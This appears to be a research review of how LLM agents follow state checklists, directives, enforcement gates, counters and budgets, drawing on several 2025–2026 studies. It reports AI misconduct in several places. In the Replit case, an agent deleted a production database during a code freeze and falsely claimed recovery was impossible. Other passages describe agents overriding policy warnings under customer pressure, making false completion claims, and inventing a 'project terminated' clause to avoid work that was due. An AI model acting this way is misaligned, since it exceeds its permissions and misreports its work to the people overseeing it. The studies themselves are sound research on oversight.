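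Training can change how strongly a model follows inserted reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* started from the same Qwen3-8B model and showed it pairs of possible actions in household tasks, one from an expert and one from the model itself. The training rewarded the model for choosing the expert's action and left it free to reason as it liked. Here are the full results of the wrong-argument test described earlier, including the model's accuracy when nobody interfered:

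| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after a wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action the wrong argument favored | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Before training, the model's own reasoning did not improve its choices, yet a wrong argument determined most of them. Text can therefore strongly influence a model even on a task where the model's own reasoning doesn't help. After training, the model followed the wrong argument far less often, but the argument still cut its accuracy by more than a third. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had learned to distrust bad arguments or had become more certain which action was right.

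### Putting the decision first

The file-lock agent did best when it reasoned before acting, but Lin and colleagues found that the reverse order can work better for cars and robots. They trained some models to reason first and then act, and others to give the decision first and then explain it.

| Training and output order | Car navigation score | Robot-arm success |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 73.5 | 62.0% |
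| Reasoning, then decision | 72.1 | 67.1% |
| Decision, then explanation | 74.5 | 69.2% |

The models in this table differ in training as well as output order. A driving model trained on an equal mixture of both orders allows a fairer comparison, because the same weights can be tested in each order. It scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first. Blacking out the camera image reduced its confidence in the correct command much more when it decided first, which suggests that it relied more on the image in that order.

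The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the file-lock result. When a car approaches an exit sign, the current image often contains everything it needs, so reasoning first adds a chance of error without supplying missing information. The file-lock agent has to combine events from several turns and apply a rule to the result. Lin and colleagues also found that reasoning first raised their least-trained car model's score from 63.7 to 68.9, and that shorter, better-organized reasoning raised the strongest model's score to 73.9. They tested only short tasks, so their results don't show whether deciding first would work for an agent that has to keep track of a long task.

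A system that outputs the command first and stops there can also act about 44 times sooner, because the car's reasoning averaged 130 tokens and its command took 3. But an operator can no longer change the turn by correcting an error in the explanation, because the model chooses the turn before writing the explanation.

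## Does showing an agent an accurate checklist stop forbidden actions?

An accurate checklist prevents some forbidden actions, but how many depends on the model, whether it reasons first, and where the checklist sits in the prompt. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave their file-moving agent a correct table of locks, it still tried to move locked files. In a larger test on a different task, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues kept the task and model fixed and changed only how the agent received the task's state.

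### The project task

The agent runs an invented procurement project for a user. Its instructions list between 5 and 18 steps, such as negotiating a price or placing an order, with the prerequisites of each. At any moment, every step has one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the agent should do if the user brings it up |
|---|---|---|
| To do | All prerequisites are complete | Carry it out once |
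| Blocked | A prerequisite is unfinished | Decline and name what is missing |
| Done | A receipt exists for the step | Confirm it, and repeat it only on an explicit order |
| Cancelled | The user has dropped the step | Decline |

Each project lasts 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order and, partway through, cancels one step and changes some prerequisites. Each project contains five traps: two requests for blocked steps, two new mentions of finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. It also contains one genuine order to redo a step, so an agent can't pass by refusing to repeat any step.

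To carry out a step, the agent writes a booking line such as `ref RC-4808/#W1941`. Here `RC-4808` is the step's completion code, which the agent has to find in its instructions, and `#W1941` is a work-order number that the user supplies with each request. A program checks these lines by exact matching, so no model has to judge the agent's prose. The agent passes a project only if it carries out every step it should and none that it shouldn't.

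Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent has to go on |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | The instructions and the conversation |
| Accurate checklist | The transcript, plus the correct status of every step, added to each user message |
| Directive | The transcript, plus one line about the requested step, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it" |
| Enforcement gate | The directive, plus code that refuses any booking the recorded state forbids |

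The checklist is always correct. The directive and the gate rely on a record that the agent's own model compiles from the instructions and that only receipts can advance. They also rely on a matcher, a separate call to the same model that works out which step the user means. The record and the matcher can both be wrong, so the checklist condition has the better information.

### The trap turn

In one 10-step project, Qwen3-235B obtained an insurance certificate on turn 15. On turn 20, the user mentioned the insurance again and gave a new work-order number, but did not ask the agent to redo the step. Under the instructions, the agent should then confirm that the step is done and book nothing. With only the transcript, the agent booked the step again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked as done, then booked it again. With the directive, it cited the first work order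 and booked nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed 248 such turns from Qwen3-235B and 227 from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. They held the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing, and sampled eight replies each time. They also replayed 100 turns per model in a version where the agent acts by calling tools. The table gives the share of replies that carried out the finished step again.

| What changed | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, tools | Qwen3.6-35B, text | Qwen3.6-35B, tools |
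|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21% | 9% | 48% | 2% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Directive added to the system prompt | 9% | 4% | 53% | 2% |
| Agent's earlier booking rewritten as prose | 36% | 8% | 49% | 2% |
| Agent's earlier booking erased | 79% | 13% | 91% | 3% |

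For Qwen3-235B, the checklist cut repeats by at least half, and in the text version a single line marking the requested step as done worked as well as the full checklist. The same checklist had no effect when placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), apparently because it was too far from the request.

The agent's own booking line affected repeats more than the checklist did. Erasing the line removed most of the evidence that the step was done, so the jump in repeats to 79% is unsurprising. Rewriting the line as prose kept the fact and changed only its form, but repeats in the text version still rose from 21% to 36%.

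The two models failed in different ways. In 42 of the 52 replies where Qwen3-235B repeated a step, it never mentioned that the step was finished. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete, and booked, as if the request were a new order. In 58 of its 103 repeats, Qwen3.6-35B wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, then added the booking line anyway. It almost never repeated a step when it had to call a tool, so many of its errors in the text version may come from a tendency to end replies with a booking line.

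### Results without reasoning

The table gives the share of projects that each model completed without error when it acted directly, with 128 projects per cell. The 15-step projects also had more prerequisites per step.

| Model and project | Transcript only | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
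| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |

The directive clearly outperformed the checklist in all four rows, and the gate clearly outperformed the directive. The checklist's advantage over the bare transcript was statistically significant only in the first row. In a second set of 15-step projects, about releasing software, Qwen3-235B scored 48% with the transcript and 44% with the checklist.

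Each 10-step project has 16 scored turns, and one mistake fails the whole project, so small differences in per-turn accuracy become larger differences in project scores. Qwen3-235B handled 91.0% of these turns correctly with the transcript and 95.6% with the checklist.

The checklist did prevent some kinds of error. Over the 128 10-step projects, it cut Qwen3-235B's repeats of finished steps from 70 to 25 and its failures to carry out an eligible step from 35 to 0. Bookings of the cancelled step hardly changed (37 and 36).

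Like the lock table, the checklist seems to have made the agent more active. In an earlier version of the test, adding the checklist raised Qwen3-235B's bookings of unrequested steps from 9 to 22 across 128 projects of 10 steps each, and from 17 to 41 across 128 projects of 18 steps each.

Unlike a checklist, a directive picks out the relevant step and states the action to take. To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues showed the checklist only on the current turn and added a line that named the requested step but gave no instruction. This line lowered Qwen3-235B's success rate from 52% to 34% on 10-step projects and changed it little on 15-step ones (46% to 49%). It helped Qwen3.6-35B, which rose from 27% to 51% on 15-step projects, still well below the 75% it reached with directives. Most of the directive's advantage therefore comes from stating the action, which fits the evidence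 from edited reasoning that models follow conclusions more than facts.

### When a refusal contains a booking line

Some of the errors counted above are debatable. An agent may write that a step is cancelled and that it will take no action, then cite the step's code and the new work order in the same sentence. The main scoring counts this citation as a booking, while an alternative scoring treats it as part of the refusal.

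| Alternative scoring, no reasoning | Transcript only | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 50% | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 66% | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 34% | 45% | 77% | 97% |

For Qwen3-235B, the gate's lead over the directive is no longer significant at either size, and neither is the directive's lead over the checklist on 10-step projects. The checklist looks much better on those projects, where it reduced repeats from 64 to 7. Nearly all of the supposed bookings of cancelled steps disappear in both text conditions, so the ones that disappear were refusals that contained a code.

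Which scoring is fairer depends on whether software or a person reads the reply. The instructions forbid the agent from writing booking lines for work it isn't doing, and software that scans for those lines would place the order regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant. A person would understand the reply as a refusal.

Tool use removes this ambiguity because the agent either calls the tool or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 ten-step projects per condition with tools. Qwen3-235B completed 34% with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The checklist almost stopped its repeats, which fell from 39 to 2, but left most of its premature executions of blocked steps, which fell from 32 to 20. Directives reduced those premature executions to 2. Qwen3.6-35B's completion rate rose only from 52% to 58% with the checklist, but reached 88% with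 both directives and the gate.

When the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model also sometimes got past the gate by carrying out the missing prerequisites first. The gate allowed every call because each was legal when the agent made it, even though the user had requested only the final step. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't asked for raised success to 96%.

### Reasoning on every turn

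The gaps narrowed when Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply:

| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Transcript only | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| 15 steps | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |

On 10-step projects, adding the checklist to the transcript didn't improve performance, and no two neighboring conditions differed significantly. On 15-step projects, the checklist improved performance by 25 points, perhaps because there was more to keep track of. On 5-step projects, the model scored 68% with the checklist and 77% without it, largely because it refused 23 genuine orders to redo a step. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B are separately trained models, so these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning less cleanly than the file-lock experiments did.

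Reasoning helped far less when the instructions didn't say to perform each step only once. Under that earlier wording, Qwen3-235B with reasoning completed only 29% of 10-step projects when working from the transcript. This failure is less serious because an agent that hasn't been given the rule can reasonably treat a second request as a second order.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, ran 32 projects per condition under the earlier wording. Without reasoning, it completed 69% with the transcript, 84% with the checklist, 94% with directives and 97% with the gate. With reasoning, it completed only 38% with the transcript but 94% with the checklist, close to its results with directives and with the gate (97% each). A strong model that reasons may therefore need only an accurate checklist, without directives or a gate.

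A model with reasoning may not need the checklist if the rule is clear. On a revised schedule of requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 projects from the transcript without the perform-once sentence and all 32 with it. With reasoning off, it completed only 4 without the sentence and 11 with it. The schedule also made a large difference, since the model had completed 22 of 32 on the old schedule with the same wording and no reasoning. The percentages in this study describe particular sets of requests, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

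### A record the agent writes itself

In another condition, the agent had to write its own ledger, marking steps as done, cancelled or to do. The harness displayed this unverified ledger instead of the accurate checklist. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, completed 70% of 10-step projects and 79% of 15-step projects with its own ledger, compared with 55% and 59% with the checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing state constrains behavior more strongly than reading it.

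Their alternative scoring undermines this, because it gives nearly the same results for the ledger (81% and 80%) and the checklist (79% and 77%). On 15-step projects, the change raises the checklist's score by 18 points and the ledger's by one, so most of the ledger's lead came from checklist agents writing booking lines inside refusals. The ledger may have prevented this just by giving the agent another line to write when it declined a cancelled step.

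The ledger also did no better than the checklist at the trap turn. At the two sizes, agents with a ledger repeated finished steps 27 and 21 times per 128 projects, compared with 25 and 19 times for agents with the checklist. In 44 of the 46 cases where a ledger agent repeated a step on the turn that mentioned it, the agent's own ledger already marked it as done.

The two conditions differ in more than who writes the record. The ledger agent gets an extra instruction to track status, writes more text on each turn, and reads about 50% more tokens over a 15-step project. Its ledger has no entry for blocked steps, while the checklist lists what each one is waiting for. In the controls in the study's appendix, the checklist appeared only on the current turn, which rules out old copies of it as an explanation. The ledger agent still did better under the main scoring, but its lead was again not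 significant under the alternative scoring. A cleaner test would show an agent a ledger written in another run, or hide the agent's own ledger from it after it writes one.

Two memory tools that added recalled text to the full transcript provide better evidence that the agent's own words have an effect. One returned similar earlier exchanges word for word, and Qwen3-235B completed 67% and 71% of projects with it. The other, Mem0, returned prose summaries, and the results were no better than with the transcript alone (43% and 45%). Mem0's summary often listed the step as complete, with its receipt number, on the same turn that the agent repeated it. With the verbatim tool, the agent never repeated a step when the recalled text included that step's original booking line. But that line differs from a summary in format as well as authorship, and the instructions define it as the format for booking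 work. The same line might work just as well if the harness wrote it.

### Disobeyed directives

Directives work only as well as the model obeys them. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model complied with a directive not to act, on 15-step projects under the earlier wording:

| Model | Directives obeyed | Projects with every such directive obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | 85.4% | 71% |
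| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 94.8% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.0% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with or without reasoning | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-35B followed only 73% of directives not to repeat a finished step, but over 90% of those about blocked or cancelled steps. DeepSeek followed all of the roughly 180 directives in each mode, but with a sample of that size, its true failure rate could still be around 2%.

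Placement mattered here too. Moving the directives from the user's message to the system prompt cut Qwen3-235B's success rate on 10-step projects from 84% to 39%, below its rate with the checklist. Success with the gate also fell, from 98% to 66%, because code can block a wrong booking but can't make the agent carry out a step that is due.

### When the stored state is wrong

The gate relies on an accurate record rather than on the agent's obedience. Zhang and colleagues tested this reliance by randomly corrupting the record while Qwen3-235B worked through 15-step projects. They marked unfinished steps as done, marked finished steps as unfinished, or deleted prerequisites. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 corruptions per project, to 41% with two, and to 6% with about six.

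Some kinds of corruption did much more damage than others. Among projects with a single corruption, falsely marking a step as done ruined all 12 projects, marking a finished step as unfinished ruined 7 of 14, and deleting a prerequisite ruined none of 16.

In these runs, the directive also contradicted the transcript, which showed that a step was still due. In the two mildest settings, wrong directives or refusals left 76 due steps undone. The agent followed the wrong directive in 56 cases, and in the other 20 it tried to book the step and the gate refused. This model usually followed the directive over the history, so a false "done" could make it skip a step without triggering a refusal.

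Errors also arose without deliberate corruption. Over 1,280 projects with the gate, Qwen3-235B left 68 due steps undone. In 35 cases, the compiled record wrongly marked the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined despite a directive to proceed, nine times citing a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist. In the remaining 16, it made a booking with a wrong code or work order.

A correct refusal can also mislead the user if the agent replies before learning of it. The gate originally notified the agent only on the following turn. For Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of the 86 replies sent before that notice read as if the work was complete. In the shop example, the refund agent would tell a customer to expect a refund that the gate had blocked. Notifying the agent in the same turn, before it replied, eliminated the problem without lowering success.

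### When the system misreads the request

Directives and gates also need to know which step the user means. The main tests used stock phrases that the matcher handled almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword every request, on 64 15-step projects with Qwen3-235B:

| Wording | Transcript only | Checklist | Directive | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 41% | 62% | 92% | 100% |
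| Reworded | 50% | 61% | 58% | 78% |

The matcher still chose the right step about 98% of the time. When it erred, it typically mistook "the major equipment acquisition" for a different equipment step. If the record listed that step as done, the agent received a firm instruction not to act, followed it, and left the work undone. The same model interpreted the new phrase correctly when given only the transcript.

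Some requests could refer to either of two eligible steps, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Instead, it booked a step on 31 of 111 such requests with the transcript, 45 with the checklist, 23 with directives and 32 with the gate. A gate that checks only whether a step is allowed will not block either one.

### Airline policies

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on the airline tasks of the public benchmark τ²-bench, where an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer under a written policy. A model compiled the policy into 16 rules that forbid particular changes. Every condition included the full policy in the prompt and covered 100 runs with Qwen3-235B as the agent, without reasoning.

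| Condition | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| State shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

Showing the state worked well here, and its pass rate can't be distinguished from the gate's. But the display gave the agent more information than the project checklist did. After the agent looked up a booking, the display listed the relevant facts and which rules already forbade a change, so it included conclusions about what the agent could do.

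In the warning condition, the harness blocked a forbidden change once and returned the reason, but carried it out if the agent repeated the call. The agent overrode eight warnings, often under pressure from the simulated customer. In one case, it cancelled an ineligible reservation as a goodwill gesture because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. The refund agent, with `identity_verified = false` in its prompt, would face the same kind of customer.

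For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no clear difference (73.0% and 75.5%), because the model broke one of these rules in only 7 of 200 runs without it. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, which an eligibility record could not catch. The even smaller Qwen3.5-9B also rarely broke the rules without a gate, so an agent's need for one doesn't depend only on its size.

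### Where enforcement made things worse

On PM-Bench, the main difficulty is noticing that a task is due. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps and picks tasks from a menu when they are due. When a task is due may depend on a phrase in the text, a clock the agent has to check, or a hidden status it has to look up. Completed tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them. The score combines missed and mistaken choices, with 1 as perfect, and each figure is the average of four runs of the same week.

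| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-written ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks the matcher thinks aren't due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the displayed record worked better than the ledger the agent wrote itself, which is further reason to doubt that writing a record constrains an agent more than reading one. The displayed record listed the condition each task was waiting for. When nothing suitable was due, it reduced Qwen3-235B's mistaken choices from 7.8 per run to 1.0. It did not get the agent to check the clock more effectively, so tasks tied to a time remained a problem.

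Directives reversed that pattern. Qwen3-235B checked the clock and other hidden information about twice as often and missed fewer tasks, but it also followed the matcher's mistakes. Only 72% of the matcher's announcements were right, and its announcements accounted for 17.5 of the agent's 20.8 false selections per run. For Qwen3.6-35B, the first gate refused 21.5 choices per run, including 16.8 correct ones, which left the agent worse off than with no help. The gate enforced a poor judgment about whether a passage of text meant that a task was due, rather than a fact a program can check, such as whether an insurance certificate has a receipt.

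### A broken code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission.

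SaaStr says the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

The freeze seems to have been only a written instruction. Masad said Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was still building a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. The case shows that an agent that can delete live data may do so despite a clear written prohibition.

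We can't tell from this case how often agents violate a freeze, because nobody counted the freezes that agents respected. We also can't conclude that the freeze had no influence, since it may have stopped many smaller changes before this one. SaaStr says the work had gone on for more than 100 hours, and the public reports don't establish whether the instruction was still in the model's prompt when it ran the command. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to Lemkin's questions, and its statement about recovery was false. Lemkin told Fortune that the agent's account of the deletion should have been challenged too.

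## Does a running count keep an agent working until the target is met?

A written count can affect what an agent does, but no experiment has shown that displaying one is enough to keep an agent working until it reaches a target. The largest gains have come from software that tracks progress and corrects the agent's actions.

A counter is harder to keep accurate than a flag. The harness can set `identity_verified` once, but `refunds_issued` needs a correct update after every refund. Each update builds on the last, so one mistake makes every later value wrong. A counter also has no bearing on most actions. An agent collecting 50 items should do much the same thing at 12 as at 13, and the count matters mainly when the agent could stop.

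### Errors in a count persist

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a series of records, one per message, with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model wrote a line that began with the number of records so far. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own lines to the true value plus 10. All 20 runs carried the error forward uncorrected, although every earlier record was still in the prompt. This fits the earlier argument that adding one to a written value is far easier than recounting. When the harness put a line with the correct count before every new message, all 20 runs returned to the true value, usually at the next step.

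Correcting the count once was less reliable than repeating it before every record. In a harder version of the task, a block of irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before every record prevented all the errors, while neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 runs. When Serval supplied the correct count only once, just after the first error, 4 of 15 runs stayed correct to the end and 5 never recovered.

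So the written number strongly affected the next number. But the task had no target, so these runs can't show whether a wrong count would make an agent stop too early.

### PushBench

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, built a benchmark called PushBench to measure whether agents keep going until they reach a requested number. It has two families of tasks:

- In RepoScan, the agent searches three open-source Python projects for files that fit a description and submits their identifiers. The target is 10, 25, 50 or 100 files, with nine tasks at each size.
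- In DataOps-lite, the agent works through a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a data table or repairing a file's metadata. The target is 3, 5, 10 or 20 jobs, with six backlogs at each size.

A program called the verifier checks each submission. Cai and colleagues kept the individual items fairly easy, so that failures would mostly reflect lost progress and not a lack of skill. They define the main measures like this:

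```
verified count       = distinct submitted items that the verifier accepts
complete             = verified count >= target
reported-count error = |reported count - verified count| / target
```

A false completion is a final message that claims success while the verified count is below the target. Premature stopping means the agent ends without claiming success, or hands the task back to the user, before reaching the target. PushBench also tracks repeated work, such as submitting the same file twice.

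Suppose an agent has to find 50 files. It makes 50 submissions and reports that it has found all 50, but 4 of the submissions are repeats and the verifier rejects another 3. The verified count is 43, so this is a false completion with a reported-count error of 7/50, or 0.14. If the agent had reported 43 and asked whether to continue, its count would have been correct, but it would still have stopped prematurely.

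The false completion could have happened in two ways, which PushBench scores the same. The agent may have kept a tally of its submissions and stopped when the tally reached 50, in which case the count governed the stop but counted the wrong thing. Or the agent may have stopped for some other reason and written "50" because the user had asked for 50.

### Why blocking a false finish was not enough

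Cai and colleagues compared three versions of the controller, the harness code that runs the agent's actions. The standard version carries out whatever the agent requests. The second blocks the agent from finishing or handing back to the user until the verified count reaches the target. The third also tracks the state of the work and uses it to repair the agent's actions. They ran each controller in two agent loops, the benchmark's own and one built with the LangGraph library. They separately tested two memory systems with no blocking.

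The table gives success rates. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the benchmark's own loop and the second for LangGraph.

| Task and model | Standard | Finish blocked | State tracking | Letta/MemGPT memory | LangGraph with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoScan, gpt-4.1-mini | 3% / 8% | 8% / 3% | 72% / 72% | 0% | 6% |
| RepoScan, gpt-4.1 | 31% / 31% | 33% / 39% | 72% / 72% | 44% | 47% |
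| RepoScan, gpt-5.4 | 31% / 17% | 47% / 22% | 69% / 78% | 72% | 72% |
| DataOps-lite, gpt-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 21% | 4% |
| DataOps-lite, gpt-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 29% | 50% | 8% |
| DataOps-lite, gpt-5.4 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 25% | 46% | 42% |

Blocking agents from finishing helped a little on RepoScan but never produced a success on DataOps-lite. The blocked agents often repeated old work instead of finding new work. With gpt-4.1 on LangGraph, about 75% of RepoScan submissions were duplicates under blocking, compared with 68% under the standard controller.

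On DataOps-lite, blocking mostly changed how runs failed. In the benchmark's own loop, gpt-5.4 stopped early in 46% of runs and ran out of steps in the rest. With blocking, it ran out of steps in every run. It completed no jobs under either controller, so early stopping can't have been its main problem.

False completions were also rarer than one might expect. On DataOps-lite, Cai and colleagues recorded them only for LangGraph with memory, in 4 of 24 runs with gpt-4.1-mini and 4 of 24 with gpt-4.1. The other agents that fell short usually stopped without claiming success or ran out of steps.

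### A controller that does part of the work

State tracking eliminated duplicate submissions on RepoScan and raised success to between 69% and 78%. The controller does much more than display a running count, so this result does not establish that the agents needed one. It also removes identifiers that the agent has already submitted, and when the agent repeats a search, it advances the search to the next unseen page. If removing duplicates leaves nothing to submit, it can turn the submission into a new search.

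Cai and colleagues tested some of these parts separately, using gpt-4.1 on LangGraph. Filtering duplicates eliminated repeated submissions, but success was no higher than with blocking (39%). Tracking which pages the agent had seen gave 44% success, with or without duplicate filtering. Success reached 72% only when the controller also kept a buffer of documents from search results, ready to submit.

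The controller therefore carried out part of the task. That would explain why gpt-4.1-mini did as well as gpt-4.1 on RepoScan with state tracking, even though it did far worse without it. On DataOps-lite, where the controller sends the agent back to unfinished jobs and makes it run the checker after an edit, the weakest model did best. Duplicates remained common there for gpt-4.1, at 57% and 60% in the two loops.

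These comparisons show that code with access to an accurate count can get more work out of an agent by enforcing the target, but none of them isolates the effect of a number in the prompt.

### Memory systems and coding products

The memory systems are better evidence of what text alone can do, because they give the agent a record without filtering or repairing its actions. LangGraph with memory stores earlier observations, status reports, submitted identifiers and searched pages. With gpt-5.4 on RepoScan, it raised success from 17% to 72% and cut duplicates from 66% to 0.5%. With gpt-4.1-mini, it made no clear difference to success. A strong model can evidently use such a record to avoid repeating itself, though the experiment doesn't isolate the count's effect.

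When gpt-5.4 fell short with memory, it had always stopped with steps left. With the state-tracking controller, it fell short only when it ran out of steps. Memory therefore nearly solved the problem of repeated work but did not keep the agent from stopping early.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4, on the larger RepoScan tasks. Both agents could request the current verified status at any time and were told to continue until it reached the target. Each solved 7 of 9 tasks with 50 files but only 3 of 9 with 100.

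A second prompt told the agents to keep a checklist of accepted files, duplicates, searched pages and the number remaining. This changed neither agent's success rate at either size. At 100 files, it raised Claude Code's duplicates by an average of 13 per task and lowered Codex's by 9, so the instruction did affect their behavior. With nine tasks per condition, a modest effect on success could have gone unnoticed.

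The identical scores suggest another explanation. If every RepoScan task with a target of 10 or 25 is solvable, then adding the 7 and 3 solved by the commercial agents makes 28 of 36, or 78%, which is also the best score of any controller in the study. Perhaps the search tool didn't return enough valid files on the remaining tasks, in which case stopping early was sometimes reasonable. Cai and colleagues do not report whether it did, and they interpret the drop at 100 as a failure of persistence.

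### Agents often stop for other reasons

An agent may stop without checking its count. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that several popular agent frameworks, including LangChain's, end the loop when the model writes a turn with no tool call. A progress update such as "I've found 20 so far" could end the run by accident. In a test of this rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

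Submitting work also seems to trigger stopping. On the AutoLab benchmark, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. Agents were more likely to stop just after a submission, whether or not their results were still improving. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions.

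Early stopping gets worse on larger jobs. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured what share of the final answers that failed its acceptance checks came from agents that had completed under a quarter of the work with more than 40% of their allowance unused. The share was 2.4% at the smallest workload and 58.9% at the largest.

### The missing test

PushBench never edits the agent's own count. A direct test would start from saved prompts in which the agent has a target of 50, then change only the displayed count:

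| True verified count | Displayed count | An agent led by the count | An agent led by the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 43 | Continues | Continues |
| 43 | 50 | Stops seven short | Continues |
| 50 | 43 | Continues | Stops |
| 50 | 50 | Stops | Stops |

The experimenter would record how often the agent tries to stop in each case, with all blocking, filtering and repairs turned off. A neutral-text control would also be useful, as would testing both a count from the harness and the agent's own tally, with and without reasoning.

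Serval's result suggests that an agent acting directly would accept a false tally and keep counting from it. If the tally also determined when the agent stopped, adding 10 to it would make the agent finish 10 items short, and subtracting 10 would make it do 10 too many.

### Does changing a displayed budget change behavior?

Several experiments have varied a related number, the token or tool-call budget shown to an agent. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested this with qwen3-coder-30B on 136 short buggy programs, running each four times per condition. Some runs had a real cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. A neutral sentence described the task only as one of a batch of evaluations.

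| What the agent read | Real limit | Bugs fixed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a budget | 40,000 | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| A budget of 1,532 tokens | 40,000 | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing about a budget | 1,532 | 53.5% | 630 |
| A neutral sentence | 1,532 | 60.7% | 602 |
| A budget of 1,532 tokens | 1,532 | 57.9% | 609 |

Under the real cap, announcing the budget did better than saying nothing (57.9% vs. 53.5%), but the neutral sentence did slightly better than both, so the gain didn't come from the budget information. Updating the remaining budget on every turn also made no difference compared with a neutral line (58.0% vs. 58.7%).

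The second row is the most relevant to stopping, because the stated budget was false. The agent spent about six times that budget, only 8% less than when it was told nothing about a budget. However, the harness prompted it for a complete new program on each turn, so it had little chance to decide to stop.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar result for single answers to competition mathematics problems. It told a model that it had a reasoning budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, while the real limit stayed at 64,000. The average response fell from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 in both cases, so the size of the stated budget made no difference. Another version of the model, trained with a 4,000-token cue, cut its average response from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 when the cue was present, but its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

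Displayed tool-call budgets look more useful. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that when Gemini-2.5-Pro couldn't see how many calls remained, it made almost the same number of web searches with a limit of 30 as with a limit of 100 (13.8 and 14.2). They then added a Budget Tracker, which displays the calls used and remaining after every tool result.

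On customer-service tasks, raising Gemini-2.5-Flash's tool-call limit from 10 to 50 increased its average number of calls from 5.4 to 6.8 with the tracker and from 6.3 to 6.6 without it. On 500 software bugs with a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, with almost the same number of calls. With the tracker, the agent may simply have submitted its work before reaching the limit.

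The tracker's prompt also includes rules for each budget level. For web search, the recommended number is three to five varied queries when at least 70% of the budget remains, and one focused query when 10% to 30% remains. Liu and colleagues had no neutral-text control, and the real limit changed along with the displayed one. The improvement could therefore come from the number, the rules, or only the two together. Agents can also plan around tool calls more easily than tokens, and Nabi's caps left them little room to plan.

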